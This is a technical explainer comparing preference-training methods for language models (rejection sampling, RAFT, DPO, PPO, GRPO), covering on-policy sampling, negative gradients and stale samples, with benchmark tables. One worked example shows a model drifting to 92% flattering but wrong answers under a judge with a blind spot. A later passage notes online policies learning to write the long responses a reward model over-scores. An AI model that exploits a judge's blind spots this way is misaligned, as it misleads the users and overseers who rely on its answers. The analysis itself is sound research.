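Developers can also repeat the process. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, samples from the current model, keeps the highest-scoring responses, trains on them and starts again. ReST similarly alternates between sampling and training. STaR, an earlier method for reasoning problems, keeps the explanations that led to a correct answer, but restarts training from the original model each round. The general approach is also known as expert iteration. A search process finds better answers than the model usually gives, and the model learns to imitate them. In their basic forms, these methods have no negative gradient.

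### Four rounds of picking the better of two

Suppose a model answers well 20% of the time. It writes two answers to each prompt, a judge always picks the better one, and the model learns to imitate the picks exactly. A pick is bad only if both answers are bad, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the trained model answers well 36% of the time. More passes over the same data don't raise that figure, because the model already imitates the picks exactly.

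If the trained model writes the next pair of answers, each round raises its success rate from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$. Starting from 20%, four rounds give 36%, 59%, 83% and 97%. Picking the best of 16 answers from the original model gives the same final rate ($1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%), but the four rounds need only eight answers per prompt. Ten rounds would need 20 answers per prompt, while a single round with the same result would need 1,024.

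Every round uses an ordinary supervised loss, so resampling can matter more than whether the loss is called supervised. DPO could also get past 36% by training on the first batch alone, because its loss keeps falling as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

Real judges make mistakes. The table shows how often the model answers well with each of three judges. When one answer is good and the other bad, the second judge picks the better one only 70% of the time. The third judge makes only one kind of mistake: it prefers wrong but flattering answers, which make up 1% of the original model's answers, to everything else.

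| Round | Perfect judge | Judge right 70% of the time | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 34% | 57% |
| 3 | 83% | 43% | 77% |
| 4 | 97% | 53% | 83% |
| 6 | 100% | 72% | 53% |
| 8 | 100% | 87% | 8% |

Random mistakes by the scorer only slow the model's progress, but the effect of a consistent mistake grows with every round. By the eighth round, 92% of the answers are flattering and wrong, whereas one round on a fixed dataset would have raised their share only from 1% to 2%. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls this kind of collapse the most important problem with rejection sampling. Training on preferred responses alone takes several rounds to change the model much, and each round moves it further towards whatever the scorer favours.

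A better reward model can therefore improve results more than extra samples. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested rejection sampling on IMDB film reviews with an ordinary reward model and with one retrained to be more cautious. With 16 samples per prompt, the win rate against human-written text was 28.4% with the ordinary model and 38.2% with the cautious one. Increasing the number of samples to 128 raised the ordinary model's win rate to only 34.2%.

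### A filter that reaches the RLHF optimum

SFT on the winners of the egg comparisons led to a different policy from RLHF's. That was a result of the filter, not of the supervised loss. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates an old statistical result that applies equally to language models. If each response from the reference model survives with probability

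$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the survivors follow exactly the policy that is optimal for KL-penalised RLHF.

In the egg example, with $\beta = 1$, this filter keeps every A, 37% of the Bs and 18% of the Ds. The reference model writes A 20% of the time, B 50% and D 30%, so the kept responses are 46% A, 42% B and 12% D, which is the RLHF optimum. SFT on enough of the kept responses would reach that optimum without any negative gradient or resampling.

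With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the filter would keep only about one B in 22,000. If the best response is also rare, the filter discards nearly everything the model writes. Developers therefore use best-of-n, which always keeps a fixed share of the samples. The same paper shows that best-of-n gives the optimal policy for a reshaped version of the reward. Resampling makes a strict filter practical, because the improved model writes more responses that pass.

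### Tests of sampling, reuse and negative gradients

Tajwar and colleagues compared these methods with DPO and PPO on increasingly realistic tasks. Besides on-policy sampling and negative gradients, they looked at sample reuse, meaning whether a method makes more than one update on each response it samples.

In the simplest task, a small network picks ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and every token has a known reward. The starting policy mostly picks tokens around 15. In one version the reward peaks at token 70, which the starting policy rarely picks, and in the other it peaks at token 20. Best-of-n training learned faster in both versions when it drew small, frequent batches from the current policy. Older samples did much less harm when the peak was at token 20.

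On fixed data, IPO found better policies than best-of-n SFT. Adding a term to the SFT loss that lowered the probability of rejected responses removed much of the difference. This is direct evidence that the negative gradient helps, because the data stayed the same. IPO's advantage was smaller when the best tokens were already likely, and in a simpler version of the experiment with one-token responses, best-of-n SFT did better than IPO.

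The next tasks used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and artificial preferences about length. In the first task the shorter response was always preferred, and in the second the response closest to the dataset's average length was. The third also favoured short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data came from a distribution skewed towards short lengths, unlike the model's own. Pref-FT did clearly worse than offline DPO in both tasks that favoured short responses. In the task that favoured average length, all the methods did about equally well.

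The table gives results for the toy task with the distant peak and for the two tasks that rewarded short responses.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Toy task, reward | Shorter wins, final length | Shorter wins with skewed data, final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
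| Online DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Using fresh samples alone beat using a negative gradient alone in the toy task, but did much worse in the first length task. Using both gave the best or joint best result every time. The lengths for PPO and RWR are very uncertain, and PPO's spread is about as large as its average. A preference for short responses also suits contrastive training unusually well, because the shorter response in any pair is the preferred one and a model can safely keep shortening its responses.

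Finally, Tajwar and colleagues used ordinary instructions, with a separate reward model in place of human judgement. Offline DPO improved on the starting model much more than Pref-FT did, both with Pythia on AlpacaFarm data and with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on UltraFeedback. Although Pref-FT trained only on the winning responses, it also raised the probability of the losing ones, probably because the two responses in a pair often have a lot in common. DPO widened the gap in probability between winners and losers, though on AlpacaFarm it lowered the probability of both.

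In the first length task, PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one. A second update helped SFT on best-of-n responses, but many more hurt it. Each SFT update on an old response pulls the policy back towards the older model that generated it, while PPO's clipping limits the influence of responses that have become too off-policy.

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that offline supervised training can be enough when good responses are already likely under the reference model. The best-of-two example is consistent with this, since a model that already answers well 90% of the time reaches 99% after one round, and later rounds can add little. But Tajwar and colleagues doubt that ordinary preference data usually meets this condition, because annotators tend to prefer much longer responses than models typically write.

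### Covering every good answer or settling on one

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the difference between forward and reverse KL divergence. SFT minimises forward KL, which they call mode-covering because it spreads probability over all the responses that are common under the target distribution. RLHF minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking and quickly concentrates probability on good responses that are already likely under the policy. Both can end at the same policy, so the argument is about what happens before training finishes.

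If the policy has one adjustable logit per response, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of response $y$ by the following amounts, plus a constant that is the same for all responses:

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the current policy and $q$ is the target. The reverse update contains a factor of $p(y)$, so it barely changes the probability of a response that the policy rarely gives. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$.

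| | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Policy before the step | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| After a forward-KL step | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| After a reverse-KL step | 67% | 7% | 26% |

The reverse step takes far more probability from the bad answer, but nearly all of it goes to the good answer that was already common. If training stopped here, the second good answer would stay rare.

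Reverse KL can be slower than forward KL when the policy rarely gives good answers. For example, if the policy gives each good answer 1% of the time and the bad answer 98%, a forward step raises the log-odds of a good answer against the bad one by 1.44, while a reverse step raises them by 0.23. Tajwar and colleagues' theorem about faster movement excludes responses with very low probability.

The forward step also assumes examples drawn from the target, which Pref-FT doesn't have. It imitates the winners in its dataset, and in the first round of the best-of-two example, only 36% of the winners were good. So at least part of its poor performance must come from imitating mediocre responses, not from covering them too evenly.

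### Fresh winners against reinforcement learning

When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better of two responses, online training still outperformed offline training on most of the datasets. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where offline SFT did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergence.

Shuffling the data from an online run did much less harm to SFT on winners than to IPO. At equal KL divergence, SFT on the shuffled data gave about the same win rate as online SFT. A good response is probably worth imitating at any point in training, whereas lowering a response's probability is most useful while the policy is likely to produce it. But training on shuffled data may still improve the model less overall. In the best-of-two example, a shuffled mixture of the winners from all four rounds would be 69% good, so a model that imitated it exactly would fall well short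 of the 97% reached online. Getting the shuffled data also requires completing an online run first.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated SFT (RAFT) with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics problems. A program checked the answers, so the judge was close to perfect. Both methods used the same prompts, with 1,024 per round and four responses to each. RAFT makes several updates per round, so some of its data is slightly stale. The paper therefore also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

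| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On Qwen, correcting for stale samples added 3.8 points to RAFT, leaving it only 0.2 points behind GRPO. Iterative DPO, which also uses wrong answers, scored 48.8. Supervised training on correct answers therefore nearly matched the best reinforcement learning method and did better than PPO when it had fresh samples and a reliable judge.

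The outcome is different when all the samples come from the original model. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on number puzzles with checkable answers. GRPO drew its samples from the current policy at each of 300 steps. The supervised version sampled once at the start, kept the correct answers and trained on them for several passes. On two sets of 100 puzzles, one easy and one of mixed difficulty, each method had 19,200 samples. GRPO scored 8.4 points higher on new puzzles after training on the easy set (74.3% against 65.9%) and 9.2 points higher after the mixed set (78.8% against 69.6%). The untrained model scored 67.3%, so supervised training barely changed its score, even though Chaudhry tuned the supervised settings in 27 trial runs and didn't tune GRPO's.

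The filter was part of the problem because it kept every correct answer. The model solved easy puzzles far more often, so the 34 hard puzzles in the mixed set supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. Lambert warns that pooling responses across prompts has the same effect. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard puzzles, where the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set reached 58% accuracy, compared with 29% for the untrained model. Keeping an equal number of answers per puzzle might have narrowed the gap with GRPO, but Chaudhry didn't test this.

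Chaudhry also tried resampling on a third set, made up of puzzles the model sometimes solved. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than a single round of supervised training on this set. Three rounds with fresh samples recovered 3.2 of those points, only slightly more than the 2.3 points by which scores could change when the same model ran on a different machine. The remaining 7.7 points can't all be attributed to wrong answers, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 100 times as often, had more of them and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry doesn't see a conflict with the RAFT results, since RAFT resampled continually and drew on about 860,000 problems.

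### What bad responses add

There is a mathematical reason why losers should matter less when samples are fresh. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For samples from the current policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R-1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The left side is the update from training only on correct answers, and the right side is the update from only penalising wrong ones. They are equal for the same reason that pushing down a policy's own samples cancels out in the SPIN theorem, so a single fully on-policy update is the same on average with either method. The identity fails on a fixed dataset, which helps explain why offline DPO and Pref-FT differ so much.

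Real training uses a limited number of samples and often several updates per batch, so the two still behave differently. Imitating one correct answer lowers the probability of everything else, including correct answers the model didn't sample. Xiong and colleagues saw this as a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed as its responses became more alike, and GRPO overtook it. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept the responses more varied and improved RAFT++ late in training, still without training on wrong answers. Negative gradients therefore help partly by preserving variety, which a developer can also do in other ways.

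Training on wrong answers can also do harm. The version of REINFORCE in these tests used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline, so when every response to a prompt was wrong, training made all of them less likely without reinforcing a better one. Removing such prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change. GRPO ignores these prompts automatically, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its lead over REINFORCE to this.

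Training only on wrong answers, the opposite extreme, works surprisingly well. Chaudhry summarises experiments from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) that tested the two kinds of feedback separately. Reinforcing only correct answers made the model more likely to succeed in a single attempt, but less likely to succeed when given many. Penalising only wrong answers often matched GRPO. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that the model has already learned what is plausible from its original training, so suppressing errors moves probability towards reasonable alternatives. It also argues that errors are easier to list than good responses, which seems doubtful for mathematics, where a problem may have one right answer and endless wrong ones.

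Suppression alone can fall short, as in the egg example. One step of size 1 that pushes down B, the evasive answer, cuts its probability from 50% to 32%. A, the cooking times, rises from 20% to 26%, but D, the remark about protein, rises from 30% to 43% because it started out more likely than A. Fresh samples would soon include D for the judge to evaluate, so a negative gradient and on-policy sampling work better together than either does alone.

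The kind of mistake matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do. The paper even trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A reasonably capable policy probably produces many near misses itself, whereas the rejected responses in a downloaded dataset may contain mistakes the policy would never make.

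## Benchmark comparisons of PPO and DPO

Developers usually choose between complete methods, such as offline DPO and PPO with a reward model. Since 2024, several groups have compared the two on standard benchmarks. PPO has usually scored higher, but its lead ranges from a fraction of a point to cases where the PPO model works and the DPO model writes gibberish. Much of that range comes from differences other than sampling new responses during training.

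### Small gaps in general use

Ivison and colleagues ran the most even comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already undergone SFT, with each method on the same five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the pairs that DPO used and took the prompts from the same dataset. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories. The model scored 56.8 before preference training.

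| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers' choices) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators' choices) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI judgements) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgements) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. This lead is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the data. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and the best dataset raised instruction following by more than 8 points over the SFT model. UltraFeedback rates each response both overall and on separate qualities. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate ratings, instead of the overall rating, raised DPO's score by 0.7 points, as much as the average gain from switching to PPO.

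PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The safety lead comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, whose volunteers apparently often preferred unsafe answers. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, while on the other four datasets the two methods were within a point of each other. In coding, the SFT model scored 45.1, and the scores after training averaged 46.4 with PPO and 43.5 with DPO, so more than half of PPO's lead is due to DPO making the model worse.

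The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by an average of 3.4 points. Ivison and colleagues caution against relying only on benchmarks with AI judges, because AlpacaEval scores can keep rising while other abilities decline.

Xu and colleagues also found a modest gap in dialogue. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 as a judge to compare the responses. PPO beat DPO 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and beat iterative DPO with reward-model labels 36 to 28, with 36 ties. Average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. By that measure, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

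### Large gaps in safety and code

The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started from a Llama 2 7B model trained to follow instructions on another dataset, Alpaca. The table gives the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a model from SafeRLHF's creators.

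| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

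DPO's safety rate rose from 55.4% to 95.8% without any fresh samples, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Extra SFT brought the model closer to the data and raised the rate by 16 points, and filtering the preference pairs accounted for the rest of the gain. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses helped because DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, even when both are unsafe. Removing pairs of two safe responses improved safety further but reduced helpfulness, since those were the only pairs whose labels reflected helpfulness. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful, so resampling didn't remove the whole gap.

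The models in the coding comparisons are all versions of Code Llama. DPO solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, which allows 1,000 attempts per problem. The programs first run on the public tests in the problem description, and only ten go on to the hidden tests. APPS, an easier set, counts a problem as solved if any of five programs is correct.

| Benchmark and model size | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
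|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on programs it had generated itself. A likely cause is DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Correct and incorrect programs share most of their text, so making the incorrect one less likely also makes ordinary syntax less likely. This damage is more apparent in code than in chat, because one bad token can break a program, while a slightly worse chat response may still win a comparison.

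DPO can still improve performance on tasks with checkable answers. In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO roughly doubled the starting model's score, though PPO did somewhat better. PPO's advantage on APPS depended on model size, and at 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse than SFT.

### What these comparisons mix together

In these comparisons, PPO differs from offline DPO in more than its use of fresh responses and a separate reward model. In the coding tasks, the kind of reward also differed, because tests gave PPO correct judgements of its new programs, which a fixed dataset can't supply. The methods also differ in computing time, and researchers rarely put equal effort into tuning both.

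The kind of reward can't explain all of the coding results. On APPS, Xu and colleagues used the same tests to label five programs per problem for iterative DPO, which still fell short of SFT. But when all five programs failed, they used a correct program from the dataset as the winner, so DPO was again learning from programs the model hadn't written. With PPO, the model received no reward on such problems until it found a solution itself.

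Ivison and colleagues tested how much the quality of a learned reward matters. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets. They tested the reward models directly by using each one to select the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model improved the average score by 5.8 points and the 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. Policies trained with PPO on these two reward models scored 62.2 and 62.8, respectively. The much better reward model therefore widened PPO's lead over DPO only from 1.2 to 1.8 points, and most of that increase came from one mathematics benchmark. The reward model that ranked test pairs most accurately produced the weakest of the four policies, which scored 61.6.

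Better rewards helped more when the training prompts resembled the test. PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 62% when it used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set. But changing the prompts can also lower scores. With a Llama 3 model, switching from UltraFeedback prompts to a mixture with more mathematics and code lowered PPO's average from 65.8 to 58.9, below both DPO's 64.1 and the SFT model's 61.3.

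PPO also takes much more compute than DPO. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Ivison and colleagues report three days for PPO plus ten hours to train the reward model, against nine hours for DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), a later report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 28 hours on two machines for PPO and four hours on one for DPO, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. A developer using DPO could put the saved time into generating and labelling new pairs, or into trying more than a dozen settings, but neither comparison does this.

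### How much tuning can change

Tuning alone can reverse the ranking of PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO scored 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, less than half the score of the SFT model it started from and far below iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy to 44.4%. On HH-RLHF, the same changes raised the reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the basic version beat DPO.

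DPO is sensitive to its settings too. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO with two other offline losses by training Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium under many settings, using about 86,000 GPU hours. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens. SimPO also averages over tokens, but drops the reference model and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. At their best settings, all three losses gave nearly the same average reward. At the 75th percentile of runs, however, DPO was far behind, and many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. The study didn't test PPO, but its results suggest that a single run with standard settings may badly underestimate what DPO can achieve.

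*Tulu 3* reports a small search that included PPO. Every run trained on UltraFeedback and started from the same early SFT model, which scored 55.7.

| Method | Settings tried | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Standard DPO scored slightly below the better PPO run, and length-normalised DPO scored 1.8 points above that run. Scores for length-normalised DPO ranged over 10.5 points, many times the gap between PPO and DPO in the even comparison on Tülu 2. Length-normalised DPO also had three times as many attempts as PPO, which favours it when only the best score counts. In a later comparison on matching prompts, PPO scored slightly below DPO, but the developers hadn't tuned the reward model and acknowledged that more effort might have put PPO ahead.

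### The case for offline training

Fresh samples take the most time and money to collect for AI agents, which may have to search the web and read pages before they answer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary for such agents. In a trial run, 50 updates with GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on 33,000 successful research sessions and then with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs.

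The table compares it with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. All six benchmarks test research or difficult question answering.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
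| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, and OffSeeker also matches some online-trained agents with 30 billion parameters or more, which is a strong result for a cheap method. However, the SFT data probably accounts for most of OffSeeker's performance, since DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points.

The preference pairs are also less "offline" than the name suggests, because they came from the policy's own responses, as in the original DPO recipe. Zhou and colleagues had the SFT model attempt each task several times, asked a stronger model to score the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. OffSeeker is therefore evidence that an agent can be trained without continual resampling, but not that it can be trained without its own responses. The reported search cost of zero covers only the training, since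 the agents that produced the data had to search the web.

Online reinforcement learning had mixed effects on other agents in the same comparison. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, it raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but lowered the score of the smaller DeepDive-9B from 15.7 to 15.1. These systems differ in data and starting model, and the main results don't include an online version of OffSeeker trained on the same tasks. The results show that offline training can be competitive among small agents, but not how online training would have changed OffSeeker's score.

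### From rivals to successive stages

The 2024 models are now obsolete, and open developers have largely stopped treating DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives. The Tülu 3 developers used DPO for general preferences, then PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the PPO stage raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% but the overall average only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the program's checks made the results noisier and lowered the GSM8K score, which is some evidence that the two kinds of reward aren't interchangeable.

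*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar sequence, with a modified GRPO in place of PPO. These are some results for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
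| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO accounted for nearly all of the gain in programming and most of the gain in chat, while reinforcement learning accounted for all of the gain in following exact instructions. DPO was applied first, when easier improvements were still available, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that off-policy pairs can still help a strong model, since every preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. More SFT on the preferred responses alone made the model worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

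The newest comparison of offline DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning comes from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of open Swiss models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 on IFEval after SFT. Offline DPO left it at 80.0, online DPO raised it to 86.1, and reinforcement learning with programmatic checks raised it to 85.8. Online DPO matched reinforcement learning even though it used only a language model's judgement of helpfulness, while reinforcement learning trained on the kind of constraint that IFEval tests.

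The Apertus team attributes this gain to on-policy training. That is plausible, but the two versions of DPO differed in other ways too. The offline version used responses from 24 other models, which a large judge model rated on four qualities. The online version used a smaller, newer judge and a different form of the DPO loss. The two versions were also much closer on a broader set of benchmarks, where online DPO averaged 54.6 and offline DPO averaged 54.0, compared with 51.4 before DPO. Mixing both kinds of data gave an average of 55.5.

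In one early search in the same project, a programming error made the "online" runs take all their responses from the initial model instead of the current policy. The best of these runs still averaged 56.1, compared with 55.4 for offline DPO on other models' responses, so at least in that search, the apparent benefit of online training had another cause.

With the 70-billion-parameter model, offline DPO came out ahead on average, but the two methods produced very different models.

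| | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Following instructions | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Average response length, in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate responses | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Offline DPO doubled the length of the responses, which probably helps explain its much higher chat score, but it did not reduce degenerate output. Online DPO kept responses short and preserved instruction following. Despite these differences, the average scores were only 0.6 points apart. The Apertus team trained the released 70-billion-parameter model with offline DPO first, to restore longer responses, and then with online DPO.

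## How old the training samples may be, and how old they are

A response can be any number of updates old when the policy trains on it, although comparisons of offline and online training treat responses as either fresh or not. This age is always zero in exact on-policy training. When a policy trains offline on the starting model's own responses, their age grows until the run ends. Generating text takes up much of a training run, so developers can save a lot of time by using somewhat older responses, as long as the policy still learns.

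### Refreshing the sampler less often

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO and varying how often they updated the copy that generated the responses to the latest weights. In the offline version, the starting model generated every response. All versions therefore trained on the model's own responses, and they differed in how old those responses were. If the copy is refreshed every 10 training updates, its responses are 0 to 9 updates old.

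For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The table gives accuracy on three sets of problems.

| Copy refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Every update (GRPO) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

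Offline training achieved about half of the possible gain on Math500. Every refreshed version did better, and the differences among them were close to the margin of error. Refreshing a hundred times less often did not measurably reduce the gain.

For open-ended chat, the evaluation used two benchmarks, each with two AI judges.

| Copy refreshed | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
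|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Every update (GRPO) | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In the first column, refreshing every 10 updates kept 97% of the gain from fully online DPO, while offline DPO kept 46%. In the last column, refreshing every 10 updates scored 7 points below online DPO, well outside the margin of error, and refreshing every 5 updates closed nearly all of that gap. Refreshing every 100 updates worked for mathematics but made chat training too unstable. This may be partly because a full pass through the 1,000 chat prompts took only 32 updates, so the same copy of the model would have answered each prompt about three times between refreshes.

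The age of the samples may not explain the whole gap between offline and refreshed training. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the reference model together with the copy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. The reward model also gave long responses higher scores, and the online policies learned to write them. To limit this effect, the researchers selected the final models by length-adjusted reward.

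### Where the loss begins

As Tang and colleagues shuffled the data from an online run more heavily, performance at a given KL divergence held steady at first and then dropped sharply. Shuffling differs slightly from staleness, because some of the moved responses come from a later policy than the one in training. But the result agrees with the chat scores, where only a large mismatch hurt performance.

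Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed measurements for preference training in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In each round, the policy generated enough summaries for $N$ updates and was then trained on them. With $N = 1$, every update uses summaries from the current policy. With $N = 64$, the run of 256 updates has four rounds, and the last update in each round uses summaries that are 63 updates old.

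PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, but slowly at first, and $N = 2$ was almost as good as $N = 1$. Stale summaries slowed PPO down, but it reached a given win rate at roughly the same KL divergence for every value of $N$. A developer could therefore make up for some staleness by training longer, if the run stays stable.

The effect of stale samples also depended on the algorithm. PPO did best with fresh summaries but lost much of its performance with stale ones. Online DPO was far more robust, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Online DPO uses two summaries per post where PPO uses one, so the researchers also tried SFT on the better of two. That method also did worse with stale summaries, which suggests that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

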